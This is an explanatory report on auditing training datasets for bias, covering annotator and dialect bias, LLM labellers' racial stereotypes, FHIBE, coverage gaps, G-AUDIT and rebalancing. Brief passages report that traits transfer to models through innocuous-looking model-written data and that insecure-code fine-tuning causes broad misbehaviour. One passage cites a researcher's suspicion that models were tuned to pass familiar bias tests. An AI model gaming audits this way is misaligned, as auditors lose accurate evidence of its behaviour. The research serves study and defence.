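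These traces matter whatever their cause, because a model can use resolution as a shortcut just as well as content. Suppose a specialist hospital and a local clinic each supply 500 scans, and 40% of the hospital's show cancer but only 10% of the clinic's. A model that recognises the source will start with a lower estimate of cancer risk for scans from the clinic. If most of the area's Black patients go to the clinic, the model will be more likely to miss their cancers. A recognition test shows only that the model could use this shortcut, so the auditor also needs a table of how labels and groups vary by source. Liu and He warn against confusing the differences they measured with social bias, noting that a dataset of indoor furniture represents the world very badly but contains almost no stereotypes.

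### A few people write most of the examples

Curated text datasets often depend on a few productive workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three sets of questions and sentences written by paid workers. In one, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, but one person wrote 24% of them. In another, 132 people wrote 11,096 questions, and five people wrote about 70% of them.

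Models learned to recognise these people. BERT, then among the best language models available, identified the most productive writers of the second set with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a writer's questions that the model found with the share of its attributions to that writer that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Including the writer's identity with each science question also raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, so the writer's identity carried information about the answers.

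Developers usually split a dataset at random, which hides this problem because the same people's questions end up in both the training data and the test data. Geva and colleagues instead held out every question by five of the less productive science writers, then repeated the test with four other sets of writers. Each time, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random set of the same size. To check that the held-out questions weren't simply harder, they ran a separate experiment with the most productive writers, moving 10% to 30% of one person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points.

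The third dataset had more than 400,000 sentence pairs from 380 people, and the effect was much weaker. Its size and more even spread of work may both have helped. Geva and colleagues did not compare social groups, and they tested a model that is now very old. Still, their recommendation to have different people write the training and test examples is sensible and takes little effort. But if all the writers are young graduates from one country, the two groups will share many of the same habits.

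A wider pool of annotators can be hard to find. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages labelled for hate and abuse, the researchers could not find suitable annotators on the usual online platforms, so they recruited and trained native speakers, with one leader per language to check quality. This is probably better than employing outsiders who miss local insults. But one leader's dialect, religion or politics could influence every label in a language, so it would be worth paying for a second leader from a different background.

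### When a dialect looks like an insult

The best-known example of annotator bias comes from datasets for detecting abusive posts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined about 25,000 tweets that paid workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The likelier a tweet was to be in African American English, according to a dialect classifier, the likelier it was to have the label "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). They trained a model on these labels and compared its results for two varieties of English:

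| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets without an "offensive" label that the model called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The model was more accurate on tweets in African American English, but it was also far more likely to mark inoffensive ones as offensive. Both figures can be true only if at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test data had the label "offensive". A model that marks nearly every tweet in the dialect as offensive will then match the labels most of the time.

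The way the tweets were collected also contributed to the bias, alongside annotators' judgement. The dataset's makers searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech list, so the African American English tweets they collected were mainly ones that contained a listed term. The dialect classifier also relies on individual words, some of which are on such lists. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the model on tweets by people who had reported their own race, which didn't require the classifier. The model still gave Black authors' tweets an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for White authors' tweets. The researchers assumed that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

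Written instructions affect labels, as does the choice of annotators. Sap and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets to new workers, about three quarters of whom were White. Workers without extra guidance said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were told the tweet's likely dialect and reminded that it might indicate the author's race. The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Without guidance, workers said that only 26.9% of the same tweets offended them personally. Annotators told to "mark anything that could offend someone" will therefore flag many more texts than those told to "mark what offends you", though neither instruction sounds biased.

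Some of that fall may come from annotators not wanting to seem prejudiced. Even so, the fall shows that a curator can change the labels considerably without changing the annotators. Before labelling a whole dataset, a team could give the same 200 items to two sets of annotators, each with a different version of the guidelines, and see which groups' labels change.

Later research also links biased labels to annotators' attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that people who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene. Adding annotators who share the same views makes the majority label more consistent but not fairer.

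### Replacing annotators with models

Many teams now use language models to label data. This avoids relying on a few tired workers, but it can spread one model's biases across the whole dataset. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each presented in two versions with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

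All 19 models were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also 31 points less likely to call its author hireable, and 18 of the 19 were more likely to call the text toxic, by 9 points on average. Professional tone is partly a matter of convention, and many human readers would judge it the same way, but the toxicity result is harder to excuse. A majority vote among the models would not help much, because nearly all of them leaned in the same direction.

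Changing only the name in a short biography had much smaller effects. Black names raised the share of texts that models called aggressive by 1.2 points, a statistically significant difference in only one model. A developer who compares 200 of a model's labels with human ones would almost certainly miss such a gap, though it could add up over a million labels. In hiring, however, every model rated people with Black or Arab names slightly more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models specifically to avoid the hiring bias that auditors look for most. If so, a clean result on a familiar test is weak evidence about a model's other labels.

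### Small datasets that change large models

A small dataset can have a disproportionate effect when a team uses it to fine-tune a large model. The model has already learned from billions of pages how to write politely, suspiciously or in a stereotyped way. Fine-tuning mostly changes which of these ways of writing it uses, and a few hundred or a few thousand consistent examples may be enough to do that.

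Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 sample conversations, 20 of which involve a customer with an Arabic name. The bank asks for extra proof of identity in 12 of those 20 (60%) but in only 98 of the other 980 (10%), perhaps because one writer based several conversations on the same fraud case. The model may well learn this difference, and nobody may notice it because it rests on so few examples. But the small numbers also make it easy to fix, since rewriting ten of the 12 conversations would bring the rate down to 10%.

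It is hard to predict how far the effect of such examples spreads. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated conversations. Improvements can spread less than developers hope, as with the Llama models whose bias decreased mainly in answers to direct questions. A team should therefore test the model on tasks outside the new data, both before and after fine-tuning.

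Examples written by another model can visibly carry its stereotypes. If most of the nurses it invents are women, most of the nurses in the dataset will be too. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then used software to remove every answer that contained anything but numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining answers sometimes named the same animal as its favourite. This happened only when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

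In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The researchers varied the size of the add-on, using 10,000 number lists per dataset. The rate at which an open model named wolves as its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the most effective size, but much smaller and larger add-ons had little effect, and in their tests the transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the instructions that preceded each conversation. Removing them during testing lowered the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

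This may be more important than the word "artifact" in the title makes it sound. Small projects that rely on model-written data often use LoRA. With another standard instruction in both training and testing, the model named wolves 98% of the time. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

The experiments measured preferences for animals, trees and bands, so they don't prove that models pass on prejudice in the same way. Bias about an ethnic group may be harder or easier to transmit. Still, reading model-written examples for offensive content isn't a complete check, even if every example looks harmless. Where possible, a team can generate the data with a model from a different family than the one being fine-tuned, then test directly how the fine-tuned model treats different groups.

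### What careful collection can achieve

FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, is the strongest case for small collections. Sony AI published it in *Nature* in November 2025, after about three years of work on the dataset. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from more than 80 countries and areas. The people gave consent and received at least their local minimum wage. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess them. The photographs also come with details of the camera, lighting, weather and pose, which help an auditor work out why a model fails on someone.

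The cost explains why such datasets are rare. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony spent about $308,500 on the images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 an image, or $380 a person, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The collectors also needed 296 annotators and 184 checkers, and Sony hired its own specialists to inspect every batch again.

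The dataset exposed faults that developers might not have thought to look for. In *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Sony AI reports that some models misjudged gender because of hairstyle, associated African ancestry with rural settings, or produced toxic language when given certain prompts about gender. An auditor could find the hairstyle problem because participants had recorded both their pronouns and their hair, whereas a table of error rates by skin colour would not have revealed it.

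FHIBE has selection biases of its own, which its makers, to their credit, documented. They aimed for equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but got too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Participants had to pass a short English test and own or borrow a digital camera or phone of reasonable quality. Residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. The team rejected very blurry photographs, so the images are probably better than those from a security camera or an old phone.

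FHIBE also has no images of children. Andrews and colleagues, several of whom worked on FHIBE, had earlier described how to include children, with a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that the team left them out because of difficulties with privacy and rights. A company whose product photographs families therefore can't use FHIBE to find out whether it works for children.

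Even FHIBE, an expensive dataset, has few people in some groups. Splitting its 1,981 people evenly among 50 combinations would give about 40 people each, and a model that made no errors on those 40 could still fail for 7% of the wider population they represent. Having about six photographs of each person, on average, doesn't make up for having few people. FHIBE can reveal large failures in a small group and moderate ones in a large group, but not small failures in a small group.

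FHIBE would be much less useful for training than for testing. Each image cost roughly $30, excluding fixed costs, so a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost about $12 billion. A model trained on FHIBE could also learn its particular people and settings, which would inflate the model's score when tested on the same images. Sony forbids training on FHIBE except to develop ways of detecting or reducing bias, partly because the labels could otherwise be used to train a model to classify people by race or gender.

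Consent is another reason. A participant can withdraw at any time, and Sony then issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one. A tester can rerun the test on the new version, but a developer can't easily remove one person's influence from a model trained on their photographs.

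## Testing a labelled dataset for gaps and hidden associations

FHIBE is unusually easy to test because its records are detailed. Many other labelled datasets include at least a few details about the people in them and how the data was collected. Before anyone trains the intended model, an auditor can use these details to find which combinations of attributes have too few examples, and which features, such as the camera used, correlate with the label for reasons unrelated to the task.

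### Finding combinations with too few examples

A dataset can include many older people and many people with dark skin but hardly any older people with dark skin. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a way to find every such gap without listing the same one repeatedly. They call any combination of attribute values a pattern, such as "women" or the narrower "women over 50". A pattern is uncovered if fewer examples match it than a threshold the auditor chooses. They suggest about 30, a common rule of thumb in statistics.

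If a pattern is uncovered, every narrower pattern inside it is uncovered too, so the auditor needs only the broadest version of each gap. Asudeh and colleagues call this a maximal uncovered pattern, meaning one that would become covered if the auditor dropped any one of its conditions.

Suppose a dataset has skin photographs of 1,000 people:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 50, lighter skin | 210 | 240 |
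| Under 50, darker skin | 60 | 22 |
| 50 or over, lighter skin | 190 | 255 |
| 50 or over, darker skin | 9 | 14 |

With a threshold of 30, the search has three steps:

1. Count each single value. The rarest is darker skin, with 105 people, so all six values are covered.
2. Count each pair of values. Of the 12 pairs, only people of 50 or over with darker skin fall short, at 23. This is a maximal uncovered pattern, because each of the two values is covered separately.
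3. Count the combinations of all three values, skipping the two inside the gap already found. Of the other six, only men under 50 with darker skin fall short, at 22. All three pairs within this combination are covered, so it is also a maximal uncovered pattern.

Three of the eight combinations in the table have fewer than 30 people, but two of them belong to the same gap, older people with darker skin. Covering that group requires adding seven people to it. Bringing all eight combinations up to 30 requires adding 45.

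Larger datasets need software because the number of patterns grows quickly. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes produce about 1.6 million (3¹³, because a pattern can also leave an attribute unspecified). One of the researchers' algorithms checks ever narrower patterns until it finds a gap, then works back to the broadest version of that gap. It can then skip every pattern broader or narrower than that one. No algorithm can guarantee a quick answer, because the list of gaps may be enormous. In 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, the researchers found several thousand of these broadest gaps. Only one involved a single attribute value and fewer than 40 involved a pair of values, so a team could start with those.

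They also searched records of 6,889 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published while investigating racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. With a threshold of 10, each individual value of sex, age, race and marital status was covered, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined two values. Only two people were Hispanic and widowed, and both had offended several times. A model could learn from them that widowed Hispanic people usually reoffend.

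To measure the effect of a gap, Asudeh and colleagues trained a model to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the records. When the training data included no Hispanic women, the model was right about fewer than half of the 20, although its overall accuracy was 76%. Adding the other 80 women to the training data in stages improved accuracy for Hispanic women and left overall accuracy unchanged. The improvement slowed at around 40 women, which the researchers consider consistent with a threshold of about 30. This is weak support because, with only 20 women in the test group, each one changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

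Someone who knows the subject has to review the list of gaps, because some combinations, such as pregnant men, are impossible. In their plan for collecting more data, the researchers also ruled out people under 20 who weren't single. This is riskier because some teenagers marry, and the rule could hide them from the audit.

### Scores for presence and balance

Some auditors summarise coverage in a score or two. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, use one for inclusivity and one for diversity. Inclusivity is the fraction of an attribute's expected values that appear in the dataset at all, averaged over the attributes. Diversity is the share of the rarest combination divided by the share of the commonest. (It differs from Hadfield and Konya's diversity score, which is closer to inclusivity.)

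The 1,000 skin photographs have a perfect inclusivity score of 1 because every value appears. Their diversity score is 9/255, or about 0.04. Inclusivity is too easy to satisfy because one person is enough for a group to count as present, and diversity is too sensitive because a single empty combination reduces it to zero. Neither score identifies who is missing, so an auditor should also publish the counts.

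Bahiru and colleagues audited five face datasets and reported that even the two best-scoring ones, FairFace and UTKFace, lacked Southeast Asian faces. But they also reported accuracy on Southeast Asian faces for models trained and tested on each of these datasets, so at least one of the two statements must be wrong.

### When wrong labels matter more than gaps

Filling gaps may help less than the experiment with Hispanic women suggests. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They measured how much less often a model recognised positive cases, such as people with high incomes, in a disadvantaged group than in an advantaged one. Removing the disadvantaged group entirely from the training data significantly widened this difference in only two of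 eight comparisons.

Mislabelling a fifth of the women in one category did at least as much harm as removing all women from the training data. In US census records, removing all women widened the gap between high-earning men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and relabelling a fifth of high-earning women as low earners widened it by the same amount. In a collection of chest X-rays, removing all women widened the gap from 1 point to 6, and relabelling a fifth of the women with a disease as healthy widened it to 9.

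Ceccon and colleagues also used the ProPublica records and found that removing all the Black defendants barely changed the gap. This doesn't contradict the result for Hispanic women, because the studies used different models and measures. A model can work for a group missing from its training data if the recorded features predict the outcome the same way for that group as for everyone else. An auditor usually can't know in advance whether this is true, so the coverage test is still worth running, but it shouldn't use up the budget for checking labels.

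The harm from wrong labels also depended on how strongly other features acted as proxies for the protected attribute. To measure this, the researchers trained a small model to predict the attribute from the other features and calculated its AUC (how reliably it ranks members of the group above everyone else, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.93 for sex in the census records and 0.68 for ethnicity in an employment dataset.

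When the researchers relabelled every positive example in the disadvantaged group as negative, the gap grew to 55 points in the census records but only 9 points in the employment data. A model that can't predict group membership from its inputs can't apply the false pattern to that group alone, so the errors spread to everyone.

The researchers also suggest that labels may be biased if a model separates positives from negatives less well in one group than in another. But missing features could cause the same difference, so a large difference is a reason to examine the labels, not proof that they are wrong.

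### How a shortcut gets into a dataset

A model can also learn from features unrelated to any group. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one that treated patients at high risk of cancer and one that saw ordinary skin complaints. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the skin to track a lesion's growth. A model trained on these images could learn to associate rulers and a certain camera with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with cancer and produced 40% more false positives on marked images.

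Shortcuts like these can lead to discrimination because they can affect some groups more than others. A phone photograph has no ruler and comes from a different kind of camera, so the model may do worst for people who use a phone app because they have no specialist nearby.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a test for such shortcuts called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) describes the method and the results below. For every recorded attribute, G-AUDIT measures utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely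 shortcut.

### Measuring utility

G-AUDIT measures utility as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible labels. It is 1 bit for a label split evenly between two values and 0 for a label that never varies. H(Y | A) is the average entropy of the label that remains once the attribute is known.

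Suppose two clinics supply equal numbers of images, and malignant lesions appear in 60% of the first clinic's images and 20% of the second's. Overall, 40% of the images show malignant lesions, so the label's entropy is 0.971 bits. Within the first clinic it is also 0.971 bits, because a 60–40 split is as uncertain as a 40–60 one. Within the second it is 0.722 bits. The average of the two clinics' entropies is 0.846 bits, so knowing the clinic removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the label.

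Suppose that half the images show women and half show men, with malignancy rates of 42% and 38%. Knowing the patient's sex reduces the entropy by about 0.001 bits, from 0.971 to 0.970. The clinic therefore gives a model roughly 100 times as much information about the diagnosis as the patient's sex does.

Raw mutual information exaggerates the utility of attributes with many values. If every patient has a unique number, that number identifies every diagnosis in the dataset but is useless for new patients. G-AUDIT therefore adjusts for the match expected by chance and rescales the result so that 1 means the attribute and label match exactly. Its scores are not in bits, and Drenkow and colleagues warn against comparing them across datasets.

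### Measuring detectability

An attribute can be a shortcut only if the model has access to it. If a spreadsheet lists the clinic's name but the images contain no sign of the clinic, an image model can't use it. To measure detectability, the auditor splits the dataset into several parts and trains auxiliary models to predict the attribute from the images. The predictions for each part come from a model trained on the others, so no model makes predictions for images it was trained on. Detectability is the mutual information between the true attribute and these predictions, again adjusted for chance.

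The diagnosis can create a false result here. An auxiliary model that recognises cancer perfectly but cannot otherwise distinguish the two clinics' images could still name the correct clinic 70% of the time, by guessing the high-risk clinic for every malignant image and the other clinic for every benign one.

In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem with an "invisible artifact". They randomly labelled some skin images as having an artifact, more often when the lesion was malignant, but did not change the images. Models still "detected" the artifact well above chance. The match between the models' predictions and the artifact labels disappeared when the researchers measured it separately within each diagnosis.

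G-AUDIT deals with this by training a separate auxiliary model for each diagnosis. The auditor should also compare the predictions within each diagnosis, as Data AUDIT does. If the auditor pools them, two models that detect no difference between the clinics can still be right 70% of the time by always predicting the more common clinic for their own diagnosis.

This separation is right when the label affects the data, as a disease affects how skin looks. It can create misleading links when the data affects the label, as in predicting death from a patient's condition. Suppose wounds and disease both cause deaths but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, so looking only at deaths creates a link between wounds and disease that doesn't exist among patients in general. In such cases, G-AUDIT uses one auxiliary model for everyone.

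### Tests with planted artifacts

Pavlak and colleagues tested their method by adding several kinds of artifact, such as image compression, to HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They varied how strongly each artifact correlated with malignancy. The method detected the artifact in 32 of 36 combinations. All four misses involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the accuracy of models trained on those images.

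Artifacts more strongly linked to the diagnosis caused larger losses when the researchers reversed that link in the test images. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This supports measuring both utility and detectability, though artificial marks are simpler than the differences between real hospitals.

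Among the collection's own attributes, the source of the image concerned the researchers most, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink markings.

### Skin images, clinical notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign. They left out images with any missing attribute. The scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
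|---|---:|---:|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size rank far above sex and skin colour. An image's size can indicate the camera or clinic it came from. The auxiliary models could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Similarly, the classifiers that Saleknia and Sabokrou tested picked up traces of resolution. An audit limited to protected attributes would have missed the three most suspicious attributes in the collection.

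The second audit used 5,201 short passages from Johns Hopkins medical records. Each passage surrounds a word such as "claims" or "refused", and its label records what that word implies about the patient. For example, "claims" expresses doubt in "the patient claims to brush twice daily" but not in "insurance claims". The three tasks covered doubts about patients' credibility, whether patients followed medical advice, and their appearance and behaviour. In the last two tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

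Race and sex are still relevant. All the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were women, and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black. A model that treats notes from paediatrics differently will therefore treat notes about Black patients differently, even if it never identifies anyone's race. A researcher using the model to estimate how often doctors use stigmatising language about Black patients could get the wrong answer.

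The third audit covered 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features, used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement, such as the patient's temperature, was missing. Ventilator use and drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable. High detectability is less informative here than for images, because the model receives many of these attributes directly as inputs. The reason they predict death matters more. A missing temperature may reflect how a hospital's staff work, and a model that relies on it could fail at a hospital where staff record temperatures differently.

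### Estimating the worst case

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues translate it into a loss of accuracy by adding an artificial attribute that the model can't miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They first give the watermark to every malignant image and no benign one, then reverse this assignment for randomly chosen images until the watermark's utility matches that of the real attribute. They train a model on these images and test it twice, once with the watermark associated with malignancy as in training, and once with it on every benign image and no malignant one.

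At the utility levels found in the skin images, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. If the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.70, for example, the model would rank a benign lesion above a malignant one in 30% of pairs instead of 10%. The estimated drop in AUC for some attributes in the intensive-care records was also as large as 0.2.

Real losses will usually be smaller than the estimate, because few attributes are as visible as a watermark and a new clinic rarely reverses an association completely. They could still exceed it, because the estimate covers one attribute at a time and several shortcuts could combine. The estimate also measures the loss across all patients, so it can't show which group would suffer most.

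### What the scores can miss

G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone recorded. The ISIC audit had no field for rulers, so it couldn't rank them. An auditor could take a few hundred images from each class, note any rulers, ink marks or plasters, and add these as attributes.

Low utility for a protected attribute doesn't rule out discrimination. The score of 0.000 for skin colour means only that malignant lesions were about equally common across the recorded skin colours. Suppose a collection has 9,500 images of lighter skin and 500 of darker skin, and 40% of each are malignant. The utility of skin colour is zero, but a model trained on the collection could still find 90% of the cancers on lighter skin and only 60% of those on darker skin. The collection would also pass a coverage test with a threshold of 30, so the difference would show up only in the error rates for each group.

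Utility also understates associations that involve small groups. If 20% of one group's images and 40% of everyone else's are malignant, utility is about 0.035 bits when the group makes up half of the dataset, but only 0.003 bits when it makes up 2%. An auditor who investigates only the highest-ranked attributes could miss a twofold difference in label rates between a small group and everyone else. Listing every group's label rate alongside its utility would help the auditor notice such differences.

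Testing attributes separately can also miss an association between the label and a combination of attributes. Suppose a hiring dataset has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Past managers hired 30% of the younger women and 30% of the older men, but 50% of each of the other two groups. The hiring rate is 40% for each sex and each age band, so neither attribute has any utility alone. Together they have a utility of about 0.03 bits. The auditor can detect this by treating sex and age as one attribute with four values. For larger tables, *humancompatible.detect* (2025) offers software that searches for the subgroups with the most bias.

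A high score can also have a legitimate explanation. Age had the fourth-highest utility in the skin images, but it is a risk factor for skin cancer, and a dermatologist would also consider it. A ventilator may predict death because doctors use one for the sickest patients. The scores don't show whether an association has a medical cause or is an accident of data collection, so the auditor needs help from someone who knows the field.

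Finally, the method still requires training auxiliary models. Testing seven attributes for two diagnoses in three parts of the dataset would take 42 of them, though they can be small. An auxiliary model that is too weak or has too few examples may miss an attribute that the intended model will later detect. Results in the intensive-care audit varied among six kinds of auxiliary model, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several.

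### Comparison with tests on a trained model

Once a model exists, an auditor can use a method called SPLIT to check whether it has picked up an attribute. The auditor removes the model's last layer, freezes the rest, and trains a new last layer to predict the attribute. If the new layer predicts better than chance, the model's internal numbers contain information about the attribute. In the intensive-care data, SPLIT and G-AUDIT ranked attributes similarly, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 depending on the auxiliary model, so G-AUDIT can give a reasonable early indication of what a model will pick up.

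SPLIT has the advantage of testing the actual model, but the auditor has to repeat it for each new one. Its results can also be misleading. On the skin images, it recovered sex with an F1 score of 0.77, but guessing is right about half the time, and G-AUDIT's chance-adjusted detectability for sex was only 0.168. A model can also contain information about an attribute without using it to make decisions.

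Individual tests of a trained model also give false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, compares the results of many such tests. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of 12 methods reported one, but seven or more never did so together. Requiring seven methods to agree therefore avoids these false alarms but misses weak shortcuts, since only five methods detected the weakest one tested.

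An auditor can check more directly whether a model relies on a shortcut by testing it on images where the usual association fails. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an audit of five trained skin-image classifiers that examined whether they relied on clinically important features. Skin images can also include other features, such as ruler marks. In the example with two clinics, if each supplied 1,000 images, the auditor would have 200 malignant images from the low-risk clinic and 400 benign ones from the high-risk clinic. A model that relies on which clinic an image came from will miss more cancers among the 200 than among the high-risk clinic's malignant images, and raise more false alarms among the 400 than among the low-risk clinic's benign ones. The auditor should set some of these images aside before training.

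## Deciding what to change after an audit

An audit often finds several problems in one dataset, and a change that fixes one may not fix the others. The table lists common findings and the usual responses to each.

| Finding | Response | What the response can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| A group has too few examples, and its error is still falling as the number grows | Collect more from the group | Wrong labels, or features that describe the group poorly |
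| Every group has enough examples, but in unhelpful proportions | Reweight or resample | Too little variety within a small group |
| Labels are wrong for one group, or measure the wrong thing | Relabel, or choose a new target | The absence of people who never entered the dataset |
| A group appears too often with a word, topic or camera | Add, rewrite or remove examples to break the association | Proxies that carry the same association |
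| The dataset suits only some of the intended users | Narrow the intended use | The needs of everyone left out |
| Nobody can establish correct labels, or the people in the data never agreed to its use | Reject the dataset | The lack of a better one |

Correcting bad labels usually comes first, whatever else the audit found. Collecting, copying or reweighting examples with bad labels only reinforces the mistakes the model learns from them.

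### Collecting more from a group

New data is worth paying for when a group's error is still falling as data is added, which a team can check with learning curves or the group scaling law. Collecting it also puts the people who supply it at risk. Suppose a speech company needs recordings of 500 people who speak a dialect with 5,000 adult speakers. It has to recruit one speaker in ten, compared with one in 100,000 for a language with 50 million speakers. If the recordings leak, or someone uses them to build software that recognises the dialect, a large part of the community is exposed.

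*I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how people experienced harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion, argues that taking data from a community without giving back something its members value is extraction, and that people should be able to refuse. Its advice to collect data in proportion to a community's size is harder to follow, because the smallest groups would then have the least precise error rate estimates. A reasonable compromise is to ask a small community only for enough data to test a model, and for training data only if the test reveals a problem.

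### Balancing the data a team already has

A team can balance the mix of examples in a dataset without collecting data from more people. It can discard examples from large groups, copy examples from small ones, or give each example a weight that sets how much it counts in training.

Including equal numbers of each group is not enough if the labels are distributed differently between groups. In the training set of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. If a team kept equal numbers of men and women, a model could still use sex to predict hair colour. The team could remove this association by keeping equal numbers of blond women, blond men, other women and other men. But the training set has only 1,387 images of blond men, so the team would have to discard 97% of its 162,770 images.

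Balancing a dataset by discarding data is wasteful but works surprisingly well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues report that it raised accuracy for the worst-served group in CelebA from 79.7% to 85.6%. Across four datasets, average accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 73.5% to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% of a more elaborate method that took about seven times as long to train. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) partly explains this by proving that discarding data can help when extreme values are common.

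The result depends on what the team equalises. When Idrissi and colleagues equalised the labels but not the groups in a set of online comments, accuracy for the worst-served combination fell from 61.3% to 51.2%. They also needed group labels on the data they used to choose between versions of a model; without them, the group-balanced models lost about ten points.

Copying rare examples is riskier than discarding common ones. A team that copies the records of 40 people ten times has 400 records of the same 40 people, and a large model may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, giving more weight to rare combinations worked only if training stopped at the right moment, while discarding examples gave more stable results. Copying also multiplies any wrong label among the 40. If the team copies records before splitting the data, the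 same people will appear in both the training set and the test set.

### Balancing captioned images

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, was the main early test of rebalancing web image data. The team trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They equalised the shares of men and women in the data and removed the correlation between gender and occupation.

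Balancing the data reduced the models' tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for pictures that gave no reason to choose either. Fine-tuning on balanced data was enough for this, because the last 10% of training largely determined the result. Associations between gender and occupations weakened more gradually, as more of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short final round of balanced training therefore probably won't remove these stereotypes.

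Balancing a dataset may not remove gender bias, partly because of proxies. Even if a dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers also tried to remove correlations between gender and a list of proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for "man" but made the occupational associations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

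Balancing the data tended to make the models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. The decline in matching disappeared when the researchers also filtered out poorly matched image-caption pairs and used a newer model design.

### When reweighting harms the group at higher risk

Balancing labels across groups can do damage if the groups really differ. One widely used scheme gives each example this weight:

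weight = (group's share × label's share) / share of examples with both

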